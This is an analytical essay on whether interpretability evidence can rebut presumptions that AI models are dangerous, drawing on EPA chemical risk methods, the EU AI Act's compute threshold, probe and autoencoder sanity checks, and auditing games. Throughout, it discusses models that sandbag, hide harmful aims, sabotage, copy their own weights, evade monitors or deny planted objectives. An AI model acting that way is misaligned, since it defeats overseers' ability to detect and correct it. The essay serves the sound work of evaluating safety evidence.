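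The developer might instead presume that the model's test scores are poor evidence of its ability because they understate it. The team would answer this presumption by finding that scores stay low when it removes whatever might make the model hold back.

Suppose the model answers 40 per cent of the virology questions correctly, and 41 per cent when researchers steer it to behave as if nobody were testing it. They then train a copy to fail on purpose. The copy also scores 40 per cent, but the same steering raises its score to 70 per cent. This suggests that the original model was trying. If the copy had stayed near 40 per cent, the researchers would have learned only that their steering does not work.

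Inactive deception features during the test would be much weaker evidence. A model may underperform because training left it with a habit of answering certain questions badly, without anything in its activations that resembles a plan to deceive, or because the testers wrote poor prompts. Anthropic says that even a developer that does not suspect sandbagging should read transcripts of failed tasks to check that the model was attempting them, train the model on the test material where possible, and test several sizes of model to look for a sudden drop in performance as size increases. None of these precautions requires examining activations, and a developer that had skipped them would have little reason to rely on a probe.

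A hidden harmful aim is even harder to rule out. The team would need to explain what drives the model's choices in situations where such an aim would matter. It would also have to test its method on models in which other researchers had planted aims without revealing what they were. Deception features could stay inactive through months of ordinary conversations even if the model had a harmful aim, because the aim might matter only when the model gains access to something like a company's servers.

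Anthropic knew of no promising way to show in general that a model is not malign, but it thought a developer might rule out particular ways for a model to become malign. For example, a model might learn many personas from its initial training text, and later training might strengthen a malign one. A developer who ruled this out would answer only the presumption that the model acquired a harmful aim in this way, much as a manufacturer explains tumours in one organ.

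A rebuttal should affect only the precautions that depend on the presumption it answers. A model with no harmful aim can still teach a user with a harmful aim, so ruling out a hidden aim in the model gives no reason to remove the filters on biology. Ruling it out might justify giving the model more freedom inside the company. A model that lacks knowledge of viruses can't be hiding that knowledge, but it may still insert a flaw into the company's software.

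### Explaining a harm and showing an absence

In the chemical cases, toxicologists observed a harm before anyone proposed a mode of action for it. Researchers traced kidney tumours in male rats to the protein alpha-2u-globulin, so EPA knew to ask whether people make an equivalent protein. The claim that they don't was a claim about absence, but it concerned one known substance that a laboratory could test for.

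AI developers often presume that a model is dangerous without having observed any harm, because their tests could not show that it is safe. The interpretability team therefore cannot start from a harm and look for the process that produced it. To show that the harm cannot happen, the team has to list every process inside the model that might produce it and search for each one, and it cannot be sure that the list is complete.

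An explanation is also easier to check than a search that finds nothing. If a manufacturer is wrong about what causes the tumours, blocking the supposed cause will leave the tumours in place. A team that searches a model and finds no harm has no such check. It can test its methods on model organisms, which contain a known harm, but it must then assume that an unknown harm would look similar inside the model.

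The difference is one of degree, since EPA also had to infer that low doses of chloroform do not cause the cell damage that leads to tumours. But EPA already knew that this damage was what had to be absent, because it had appeared at higher doses.

The comparison with chemicals works best when a test gives an alarming result and the team can trace it to a cause that would be absent in actual use. Suppose a model scores 80 per cent on a virology test, far above the developer's threshold for concern. The team finds that most of the questions had leaked into the training text and that the model recognises them and retrieves stored answers. When the team ablates the direction involved in recognising the questions, the score falls to 45 per cent. On new questions of the same difficulty, the model scores 45 per cent with or without the ablation.

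This argument follows EPA's framework closely. Recognition and retrieval are the key events, and ablation is the blocking experiment. The human relevance question becomes whether real users would trigger the same process, and someone planning an attack is unlikely to ask the test questions word for word. The developer can therefore disregard the 80 per cent score. It must still explain or accept the 45 per cent score, just as EPA still counts tumours elsewhere in the body after excluding the kidney tumours. The internal evidence may also add less than it seems to, because new questions alone would have revealed the drop. It mainly helps explain why the score fell.

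Explanations of a model's conduct are harder to use in this way. Suppose that during a staged exercise a model tries to copy its own weights to an outside server, and its activations suggest that it treated the scene as fiction. The developer may argue that the model would not do this in a real situation. But the model might well mistake a real situation for fiction too, and act the same way. The developer also has to apply the argument consistently. If signs that the model treated an exercise as fiction excuse bad behaviour, the same signs make good behaviour in other exercises less reassuring. A developer that checks for them only after alarming results will discount some failures while still counting passes that are equally doubtful.

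### The EU's presumption about large models

The European Union's AI Act contains a presumption that resembles a chemical default more closely than a company's own policy does. It is a legal rule for all providers of general-purpose AI models (those that can competently perform a wide range of tasks), and it includes a procedure for rebuttal. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online text, the law presumes that such a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A model with these capabilities is classed as one "with systemic risk", and its provider must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.

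The presumption concerns a model's knowledge and skill, and it relies on the scale of training alone, so it applies even if nobody has observed a harm or an alarming test score. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) acknowledge that training compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. But compute combines model size and the amount of training data in a single number that providers can estimate fairly easily. Like EPA's defaults, the presumption also saves officials from deciding each case from scratch.

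*Article 52*, in the European Commission's online text, lets providers contest the presumption. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. With the notification, the provider may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks. If the arguments do not show this, the Commission must reject them.

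#### What the Commission accepts as argument

The guidelines do not bind providers, but they set out how the Commission intends to apply the law. A provider's most direct argument is that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the best models improve. A provider can therefore succeed by showing that its model has fallen behind its rivals, without showing that the model is safe.

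The European Commission puts the burden of evidence on the provider and will consider whether its arguments are "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. Evidence that supports and undermines the presumption equally would probably fail this test. With the same evidence, EPA would carry both possibilities through its assessment.

Providers should submit their model's actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission also strongly advises them to include any other information relevant to the model's capabilities, such as its architecture, its parameter count, how they selected and processed the training data, and which tools the model is likely to use. The guidelines do not mention interpretability evidence. A provider could include it because the list is open, but the guidelines do not indicate how much weight it would carry.

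Timing makes such evidence hard to use. Providers must estimate their training compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, they must notify the Commission within two weeks, before there are finished weights to examine. The Commission therefore accepts forecasts, but a provider can use smaller models to predict a larger model's benchmark score more easily than what researchers will find inside it.

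The procedure has no obvious place for a discovery made later. If the Commission used a separate list of criteria to designate a model as posing systemic risk, Article 52 allows the provider to request reassessment six months after the designation. The provider must give new reasons, which could presumably include an interpretability result. The article has no such provision for a model that the Commission classified because of its training compute.

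Even with a finished model, the provider would struggle to show from activations alone that the model is behind the frontier. It can compare its benchmark scores with those published for the most advanced models, but it usually cannot see competitors' activations. Internal evidence would be more useful in support of the benchmarks. If the Commission suspected that low scores came from sandbagging, a steering experiment could help to show that the model was performing as well as it could.

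A provider may also concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it presents no systemic risk. The Commission does not accept existing or planned mitigations as grounds for this argument. A probe that interrupts conversations about viruses would be a mitigation, so it would not support the provider's case. Proof that the model lacks a whole body of knowledge seems closer to the "specific characteristics" that Article 52 mentions. But systemic risks include serious effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, so a convincing finding about virology would leave many other risks unaddressed.

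The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially or turn out to have been incomplete or misleading.

Outsiders may find it hard to learn from other providers' attempts. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but not the arguments that providers make. The Commission promises in its guidelines to give reasons for each decision, but the guidelines don't state that anyone other than the provider will see them.

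#### Who would check the evidence

More providers may soon have a reason to contest the presumption. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. The threshold dates from 2023, and the Commission had not committed to updating it. Many of these models will probably be well behind the most advanced ones, and their providers could use ordinary benchmarks to argue against the presumption.

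The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission's AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information on 29 August, including questions about safety and outside evaluations. If the answers are insufficient, the office may evaluate a model itself.

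*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. It also describes an open letter in which several civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers objected that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' claims about themselves. They wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims. Interpretability evidence would be especially hard to verify, because the provider holds the weights, chooses the features and runs the experiments. A regulator can rerun a benchmark with access only to the model's answers, but it needs access to the activations to repeat an ablation.

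### An interpretability argument from start to finish

The sketch in Anthropic's 2024 post shows what a complete interpretability argument might look like, tying each claim to a method of checking it. Its results were imaginary, and its author, who was not speaking for Anthropic as a whole, thought none of the sketches in the post fully succeeds.

The sketch deals with sabotage by the model, which includes quietly damaging the work of an organisation that uses it, hiding abilities (sandbagging) or motives until after release, and undermining the systems that oversee it. It does not try to show that the model lacks dangerous knowledge, because the imagined developer has already failed to rule that out.

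#### The two claims

The first claim, which Anthropic labels C1.1, is that the model cannot sabotage an organisation or undermine oversight without its features triggering a monitor, after which people analyse the session in detail. In EPA's terms, the features are key events, and the claim is that every route to the harm passes through at least one of them. This is more ambitious than explaining one set of tumours, because it also covers EPA's step of asking about other modes of action.

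If the monitor detects a feature of moderate concern, such as one for deception, it tells the user and, if the user has agreed, saves the conversation for study. It doesn't end the session, because such a feature may be active in harmless conversations. If it detects a feature of high concern, such as one for intent to carry out a harmful plan, it ends the session. If these features activate more than a handful of times after release, the developer withdraws the model and returns to a weaker one.

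EPA would class this monitoring as risk management, not risk assessment. A manufacturer that shows people lack alpha-2u-globulin does not have to keep testing its customers for the protein. The developer in the sketch is safe only while the monitor runs, so its evidence might justify replacing one precaution with another, but not removing them all. Monitoring also offers no protection once someone has stolen the weights, as Anthropic notes about another sketch in the post.

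The other claim, C1.2, is that the developer would catch the model if it changed its apparent abilities, motives or behaviour depending on whether it was being tested. Its closest counterpart in EPA's framework is human relevance, since both concern whether a test result carries over to the setting that matters. But the manufacturer of a chemical that causes kidney tumours in male rats wants to show that the result does not carry over, while the AI developer has good test results and wants to show that they do.

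The main evidence for C1.2 comes from steering the model's belief about whether it is being tested. The imagined developer runs capability tests and "honeypots", staged situations in which a malign model would have a reason to misbehave. The model never misbehaves when it believes nobody is watching, and its features of concern are about equally active whether or not it believes it is being tested. As in a blocking experiment, the researchers change only the suspected cause. But steering may push the activations into patterns that never occur in normal use, so the model might notice something is wrong or behave oddly for reasons unrelated to its beliefs.

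The developer also never uses the features in training. If training penalised the model whenever a deception feature was active, the model might learn to deceive without activating the feature. The chemical framework needs no such rule because testing rats for tumours does not make the tumours harder to detect.

#### The four validation steps

The first validation step, V1.1, tests whether the features detect bad behaviour in three model organisms. The developer can find the features once in the base model, before the later training that turns it into a usable assistant, and check that they still work in model organisms derived from it. Or it can repeat the whole search on each model organism without using information about how it was trained. The second method takes more work but does not depend on features keeping their meaning through later training.

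The imagined results fit EPA's considerations. The features would show consistency by activating in every instance of misbehaviour, and specificity by staying inactive in situations the developer considers benign. Switching them off corresponds to a blocking experiment, though stopping the misbehaviour this way would not prove that it could never arise without those features.

Specificity may be harder to establish. Anthropic points out that a feature for intending to carry out a harmful plan would probably activate while the model was writing about the Harry Potter villain Voldemort. Whether a feature is worrying may depend on the circuit it belongs to, in which case the developer would have to monitor circuits instead.

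V1.2 deals with features that the sparse autoencoder never learned. The developer first measures how many training examples it takes to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in a particular context. It then measures how often a pattern has to occur before the autoencoder learns a feature for it. If a backdoor takes *b* examples and a feature takes *r* occurrences, a random fraction *q* of the training data will contain about *q* × *b* of the backdoor examples, so the developer needs

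*q* × *b* ≥ *r*, or *q* ≥ *r* / *b*.

Suppose that planting a backdoor takes 1,000 training examples and an autoencoder needs 100 of them to learn the corresponding feature. A random tenth of the data would contain enough on average, but would fall short almost half the time. A 13 per cent sample would fall short well under 1 per cent of the time. If the backdoor took only 50 examples, even the full training data would contain too few for the autoencoder to learn the feature. Anthropic acknowledges that the real numbers might be like this.

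The calculation also assumes that a deliberate backdoor takes fewer examples than harmful behaviour that develops by accident. If that is wrong, a developer could pass this step and still miss accidental harmful behaviour. The EPA has the same concern about modes of action that nobody has looked for properly.

V1.3 checks the "truth" features that the steering experiment relies on. The developer observes when these features activate, then manipulates them to see whether the model acts as though it believed the statement in question. The developer does this in settings close to the sandbagging tests, so that the result is likely to hold there. A chemical manufacturer does something similar when it shows that a liver enzyme in the blood is a good measure of cell death.

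In V1.4, a red team of researchers tries to defeat the whole procedure by building a misaligned model that can do harm in some specific context without detection. A blue team then runs every search and safeguard on the model. The red team knows the blue team's methods but not the particular features it monitors. It must also explain how the behaviour could plausibly arise in training, for example from planted corrupted data. In the sketch, the blue team catches every such model. EPA's outside reviewers have a loosely similar role, but they examine a manufacturer's studies and do not invent a chemical whose harms those studies would miss.

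Anthropic describes this contest as the ultimate backstop for the argument, but it is unclear what would count as passing. The blue team might lose one round, improve its methods and win all the later ones. Its methods might then be sound, or it might have adapted to the kinds of model this red team knows how to build. Repeated rounds are expensive and model organisms are hard to make, so there may be few kinds to try. The rule about plausible explanations can also bias the result, since a strict reading excludes attacks that might really happen and a loose one lets the red team plant backdoors that would never arise in practice.

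Both V1.1 and V1.4 assume that the model organisms resemble the models a developer should worry about. If harmful aims arise differently in real training, success on the model organisms would be much less reassuring.

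## Showing that an internal signal is a cause

In Anthropic's sketch, an imagined developer uses features to raise an alarm and to argue that the model could not do serious harm without setting it off. That argument holds only if the features help produce the harm, whereas an alarm can work even if they only accompany it. Researchers have several ways to test whether features play this causal role. They have also found that some popular interpretability results look nearly as good when the network contains nothing to find.

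### Why an accurate probe is not enough

The virus team's probe may score well only because it has learned the names of a few viruses. A flexible probe is especially likely to do this, since it can memorise which words go with which label. The accuracy then depends more on the probe and the passages than on what the model computed.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes on the activations of ELMo, an early language model, to label each word in a sentence with its part of speech. They then built a control task that used the same 45 labels but contained no grammar. Each word in the vocabulary received a random label and kept it wherever it appeared, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. They reasoned that a probe could do well on this task only by memorising words, and they defined

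selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network was far better at memorising. When Hewitt and Liang cut its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, its selectivity rose to 16.6 points and its accuracy on the real task barely changed.

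The virus team could toss a coin to label each organism named in its passages, then train the probe to predict those labels. If the probe scores 95 per cent on the real labels and 91 per cent on the coin-toss labels, its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, is 4 points, and it may have done little more than memorise names. A simpler probe that scores 93 and 58 per cent has a selectivity of 35 points and is probably detecting something besides names.

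*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still recommends this check, and researchers adapt it to the shortcut they are concerned about. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes read internal states from successive points in a model's written reasoning, and a state's position made its label easier to predict. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main results still beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

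The random-label check may make a probe look worse than it is. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe built from prompts scored 74.48 per cent on a random-label task, although other experiments in the paper suggested that the probe was learning little by itself. The researchers questioned the assumption that a model's activations cannot help with a random task. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to suspect a probe, but it doesn't prove that the probe is worthless.

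### Testing the method on an untrained network

A selective probe may still detect something that the model merely passes along from its input. Researchers can check for this by repeating the analysis on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience experiment of 2009. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. They had tested a great many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance. The paper proposes that interpretability researchers compare their result with the results from *B* randomised copies of the network:

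*p* = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the real network) / (*B* + 1).

A small *p* means random networks rarely do as well. With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/21, just under the usual 5 per cent cut-off.

One experiment used probes to separate positive from negative film reviews in the activations of BERT, an older language model. The probes did better than chance at every layer, but a test could not distinguish the trained BERT from 100 random copies at any layer. When the probes identified parts of speech instead, the test could distinguish the trained model only at the middle layers.

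A third experiment had a better result. Probes estimated the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model. For comparison, the researchers kept the model's learned representations of words and randomised only the layers above them. Probes on the word representations alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in location, and probes on the output of the random layers explained about 38 per cent. Probes on the trained model's final layers did clearly better, so the model had learned something about geography beyond what the place names supplied.

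BERT may well contain information about sentiment, but a probe's success is poor evidence of this, because even layers with random weights preserve much of the information in the words. A passage about making a virus spread also contains telling words, which a probe could find in an untrained network. If the virus team's probe does as well on an untrained copy of the model, it is probably measuring the wording of the prompt. Its flat reading on the hardest test questions might then mean only that those questions use different words.

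### Ablation, patching and steering

To learn whether a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and watch the model's behaviour. EPA similarly looks for experiments that block a key event.

Ablation tests whether the model depends on a component by removing it. If removing the virus direction lowers the model's virology score but not its scores in other subjects, the team should also remove a few random directions to check that the drop is specific to the virus direction.

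A virology score that stays the same after the direction is removed is harder to interpret. The model may not use the direction, or other components may compensate for its loss, which researchers call the "hydra effect". A developer therefore can't conclude that a component is harmless just because removing it made no difference.

Activation patching tests whether a component carries a particular piece of information. Researchers run the model on two inputs and copy the component's activation from one run into the other. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, illustrates this with addition. The sum 17 + 25 requires carrying a one, but 30 + 47 does not. If certain features encode whether to carry a one, copying them from the second run into the first should change the model's answer from 42 to 32. General damage to the model would be unlikely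 to produce exactly 32.

Patching also uses only values that the model itself produces, whereas ablation and steering may push it into states that never occur in use. But the result depends on which two inputs the researchers choose. If the virus team's two inputs differ in both organism and laboratory method, a successful patch won't show which of these differences the component carries.

Steering tests whether a signal is enough to change behaviour. The team adds the signal's direction while the model answers an ordinary microbiology question and checks whether the answer turns to transmissibility. Adding a large enough vector in almost any direction will change something, so the team should also try random directions of the same length. Even a clear success doesn't show that the model normally relies on the direction, because a model that lies when researchers add a deception direction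 might also lie without it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes an invented network in which ablation and steering lead to different conclusions. The network's input is 0 or 1. Two components each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. Removing one component doesn't change the output, because the other still carries the input. A researcher who ablated them one at a time would therefore conclude that neither matters. But if the researcher steers either component to 1 when the input is 0, the output changes from 0 to 1.

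### What a circuit's faithfulness score leaves open

When researchers propose a circuit as the explanation of a behaviour, they often test it by ablating everything outside the circuit. The faithfulness score measures how much of the behaviour remains. In the version that Mueller and colleagues use,

faithfulness = (*m*(C) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(N) − *m*(∅)).

Here *m* measures how much higher the model scores one answer than another, N is the full network, C is the circuit alone, and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. If the full network scores the right answer higher by 5, the circuit by 4.6 and the fully ablated network by 1, faithfulness is (4.6 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.9.

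A score near 1 means that the circuit can reproduce the behaviour on the tested inputs, but another circuit may do so equally well. In the invented network, A alone, B alone, and both together each score 1. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't identify the correct one, because A and B are the same size. Setting each component to 1 shows that the correct circuit contains both, since only that circuit predicts what happens.

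Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such duplicates in trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which equals 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and each circuit could be validly interpreted as a set of logic gates in an average of 535.8 ways. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for neurons that responded to interventions as they would if the network were running one of those algorithms. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

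The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. No network had exactly one interpretation. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently. One of their results gives some support for this, because networks that learned several logic functions at once had fewer explanations for each, at least up to four functions, and a language model learns a great many tasks. But Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales has to show why.

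Another reply is that an explanation needn't be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. Researchers have already debated this point about patching. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues warned that patching can activate a pathway that is dormant in normal use and so misrepresent how the model works. Wu and colleagues answered that the method in question still met the practical goals of prediction and control.

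That may be good enough for an engineer who wants to adjust a model's behaviour, but whether it justifies relaxing a safeguard depends on the claim. In the earlier example of leaked test questions, ablating the direction for recognising them cut the model's score from 80 to 45 per cent. The existence of other circuits would not change that measured effect. However, a single alternative circuit would refute a claim that the model can give weapons advice only through one particular circuit.

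### Whether all such harm needs the feature

The first claim in Anthropic's sketch, that sabotage cannot escape the monitored features, is of this fragile kind. Its main causal evidence is an imagined test in which switching off those features stops three model organisms from misbehaving. That result would show that the features play a causal role, but the claim requires much more than that.

Such an experiment shows that a given model needed those features in order to misbehave in the situations tested. A different model, or the same model in a new situation, might commit sabotage through another combination of features, through features that the autoencoder never learned, or through a process that does not divide cleanly into features. Anthropic acknowledges, for example, that representations could change during a long session, letting the model plan in ways that the learned features do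 not capture. This problem probably gets worse as models become more capable, because they have more ways to cause the same harm.

Three models is also a small sample. Suppose that sabotage doesn't depend on the monitored features in 30 per cent of the malign models that training could produce. If the developer drew three malign models at random, there would be about a 34 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) that all three needed the features, giving a perfect result even though the claim was badly wrong. In practice, researchers build the kinds of model organisms they know how to build rather than drawing them at random, which could make the sample even less informative.

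A defender of the sketch can reply that a safeguard can be useful without being certain. If the model organisms were varied and realistic, and the misbehaviour depended on the same feature in all of them, it would be reasonable to expect monitoring that feature to catch most attempts by a new model. This assumes that the researchers found the feature without searching through examples of the misbehaviour, since a search over enough features will turn up one that fits any handful of cases. Combined with a plan for shutting the model down after an alarm, such monitoring could reduce the risk considerably.

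The reply is sound, but it supports only the weaker claim that a detector probably catches most sabotage. The developer would still have to measure how much the detector misses, and the reply gives no grounds for telling an assessor that undetected sabotage is impossible.

### Sparse autoencoders against random baselines

The sketch also depends on sparse autoencoders being able to find the relevant features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. About 20 features were active at a time, and some were much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder reconstructed these activations fairly well, accounting for about 71 per cent of their variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent, and nearly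 all of them in an easier test where all features were equally common.

The autoencoders found mostly common features. This is a serious weakness for safety work, because an intention to sabotage an organisation is presumably rare in the text an autoencoder learns from.

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so researchers usually judge autoencoders by indirect tests. Korznikov and colleagues checked those tests on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. They compared ordinary autoencoders with restricted versions, in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values:

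| Test | Restricted version | Ordinary autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| How well a short description predicts when an entry is active | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| How well a single entry detects a concept such as sentiment | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| How cleanly an edit changes one fact and leaves others alone | 0.73 | 0.72 |

An edit passes the last test if, for instance, the model now places Paris in Japan but still answers that people there speak French.

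The result is less damning than it looks in the table. The strongest restricted version let each direction move until its cosine similarity with its random starting point fell to 0.8. In a space with thousands of dimensions, that is enough movement to reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any target, so the directions could still learn. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, editing scores fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the ordinary autoencoder. Completely random directions did match the ordinary autoencoder at detecting concepts in one setting, where both scored 0.70. Each autoencoder had 73,728 entries, so some would fit almost any concept by chance.

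Other comparisons support the same conclusion. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2025 report by Heap and colleagues that sparse autoencoders find apparently interpretable features even in transformers with random weights. Mueller and colleagues found that autoencoder features were no better than a model's raw neurons for locating the variables that control its answers. The best method used the target variable to guide how it learned its directions.

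Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves. Anthropic's sketch is also partly protected from this criticism because it relies on tests with model organisms and doesn't assume that features are real units of the model's reasoning. A direction that reliably catches planted misbehaviour is useful whatever it represents. But without that assumption, the developer has one less reason to trust the direction beyond those tests. A direction that really represented deception might detect kinds that nobody had tested, whereas one that merely happened to fit three model organisms might not. The imagined developer also chooses features partly by their automatically generated labels, but the restricted autoencoders did almost as well as ordinary ones on a test of such labels.

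### Where circuit methods have passed

Methods for finding circuits have done better against random controls. Mueller and colleagues compared them on four tasks, including arithmetic and school science questions, in language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They measured how far each method's circuits fell short of perfect faithfulness, averaged over many circuit sizes, so 0 is the best score. Random circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75. The best method overall scored between 0.00 and 0.22, depending on the model and task. This large gap is good evidence that the method finds components that matter.

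The benchmark also includes a model that the researchers trained to use a known circuit, so they can check whether a method finds the right connections. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the most accurate method scored 0.81 and the one with the best overall faithfulness scored 0.71. A third method, which patches each connection separately, scored 0.28, though its faithfulness score on a task with GPT-2, an older language model, was a nearly perfect 0.02. The researchers suggest that they may have run this slow method on too few examples, and that testing connections one at a time can miss how they work together. The comparison is limited because it includes only one model of this kind, but it suggests that a method can find faithful circuits in one network and the wrong connections in another.

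Mueller and colleagues concluded that their results increase confidence in the field's progress. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reported further gains on the same benchmark. Teams improved their circuits by combining several methods and by leaving out components whose effects were unstable. They also located variables better by reading activations with more flexible, nonlinear methods. The gains in locating variables call for more caution, because a sufficiently flexible method can make an algorithm seem to fit a network that does not implement it.

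The tasks are also much simpler than anything in a safety case, and each has a short, known answer. The best overall method had its worst score on the harder science questions, which are still at school level. Designing a virus involves many steps and has no answer key, so success on this benchmark is weak evidence that the same methods could explain how a model does it.

### What an assessor should ask for

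Before the decisive experiments, the developer should write down which signal it will test, where in the model the signal is, which behaviour it expects to change and by roughly how much, and what result would count against the hypothesis. A team that searches 73,728 autoencoder entries for a match, using the usual 5 per cent cut-off, should expect about 3,700 matches by chance. The developer can explore freely to find a promising signal, but it should then test that signal on prompts not used in the search. It should also state whether it claims the signal accompanies the behaviour, causes it, or is necessary for it.

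The developer should run the same analysis where there is nothing to find. For a probe, this means shuffled labels and copies of the model with random weights, at least 20 of them if the developer wants to apply the 5 per cent cut-off. For an autoencoder, it means a version with random directions. For ablation, the developer should compare its chosen direction with random directions in the trained model, and its chosen circuit with random circuits of the same size. An untrained copy is not a useful control for ablation because it cannot answer virology questions even before anything is removed. Several of these controls reuse the trained model and require little extra computation.

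Interventions should work both when they remove the signal and when they add it. If the developer believes that a certain direction makes a model sandbag, removing the direction should raise the score of a copy trained to fail, and adding it should lower the score of a copy that is trying. If only the removal works, the direction may be one of several things that sandbagging requires. If only the addition works, the direction can produce sandbagging, but the copy trained to fail may have another way of doing it. A developer that claims the direction is necessary for sandbagging should also remove suspected backups together, because removing them one at a time can miss them.

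Finally, another team should reach the same conclusion by a different method. If the developer found its virus direction with a probe, the second team could use activation patching on new passages, without seeing the developer's labels. A second probe trained on the same passages would add little evidence, since both probes may have learned the same names. If the two methods give different results, the assessor should treat the causal claim as unproven and keep the default.

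## Measuring what the method misses, and whether the result carries over

A signal can help cause a behaviour and still be a poor basis for clearing a model. Even if the virus team has shown that its direction contributes to the model's answers, a flat reading on the hardest test questions could also come from a probe that never responds to anything. The team therefore has to measure how often its probe stays flat on models that do have the knowledge.

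### Why the investigators must not know the answer

Suppose the team tests its probe on 40 models, 20 that have learned the dangerous material and 20 that have not. The probe flags 12 of the first group and 1 of the second. Its miss rate is 8 out of 20, or 40 per cent, and its false alarm rate is 1 out of 20, or 5 per cent. If the team lowers the cut-off, the probe will usually catch more of the dangerous models but also flag more of the harmless ones. A miss rate therefore means little unless the team also gives the false alarm rate at the same cut-off.

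The people who run the probe should not know which models are which. They have to choose a layer, a way of averaging over tokens, a set of ordinary conversations for comparison and a cut-off. Someone who knows the answers can, in good faith, keep adjusting these choices until the two groups separate, and the settings that work on these 40 models may fail on the next one. Blinding also puts investigators in the same position as a real assessor, who has to judge a model without knowing the answer. Including harmless models is just as important, because without them an investigator who suspected every model would get a perfect score.

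Researchers call this kind of exercise an auditing game. Anthropic's sketch described a hypothetical contest between red and blue teams, but researchers have since run real ones.

### One hidden objective, then 56 models

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes an influential game in which teams investigated a model without knowing its objective. Marks and colleagues had trained the model, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, to exploit the biases of reward models, the automated graders that score a model's answers during training, and to deny doing so. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026). That is encouraging, but we can learn little from four attempts on one model about how often the same methods would miss a different objective. The same teams also can't repeat the test on this model, because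 they now know its objective.

Sheshadri and colleagues got around this by replacing the human investigators with an AI agent, which can start afresh each time. They chose 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one of which worked better than the other. Combining the behaviours and methods gave 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

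The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and could always chat with the model under investigation. In most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any was right. This is a generous standard, since an auditor who names ten possible problems has not shown that any of them is real.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of its runs. The best tools used a second AI model to write many varied prompts, without using the tested model's internals. The most successful tool raised the rate to 58.0 per cent.

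The tools that used activations helped mainly on the easier models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and had the same training against confession. Where that training was stronger, the agent did worse with these tools than without them, by 3.5 points on one group and 3.8 on the other. One tool, which steered models towards honesty, reduced the overall success rate to 22.3 per cent. The steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads.

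Sparse autoencoders helped little on average, but they made a large difference in one case. A model had learned to argue against regulating AI whenever a user raised specific legislation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 8 with an autoencoder that showed active features about AI governance and criticism of government. It succeeded in 15 runs with each of two of the prompting tools.

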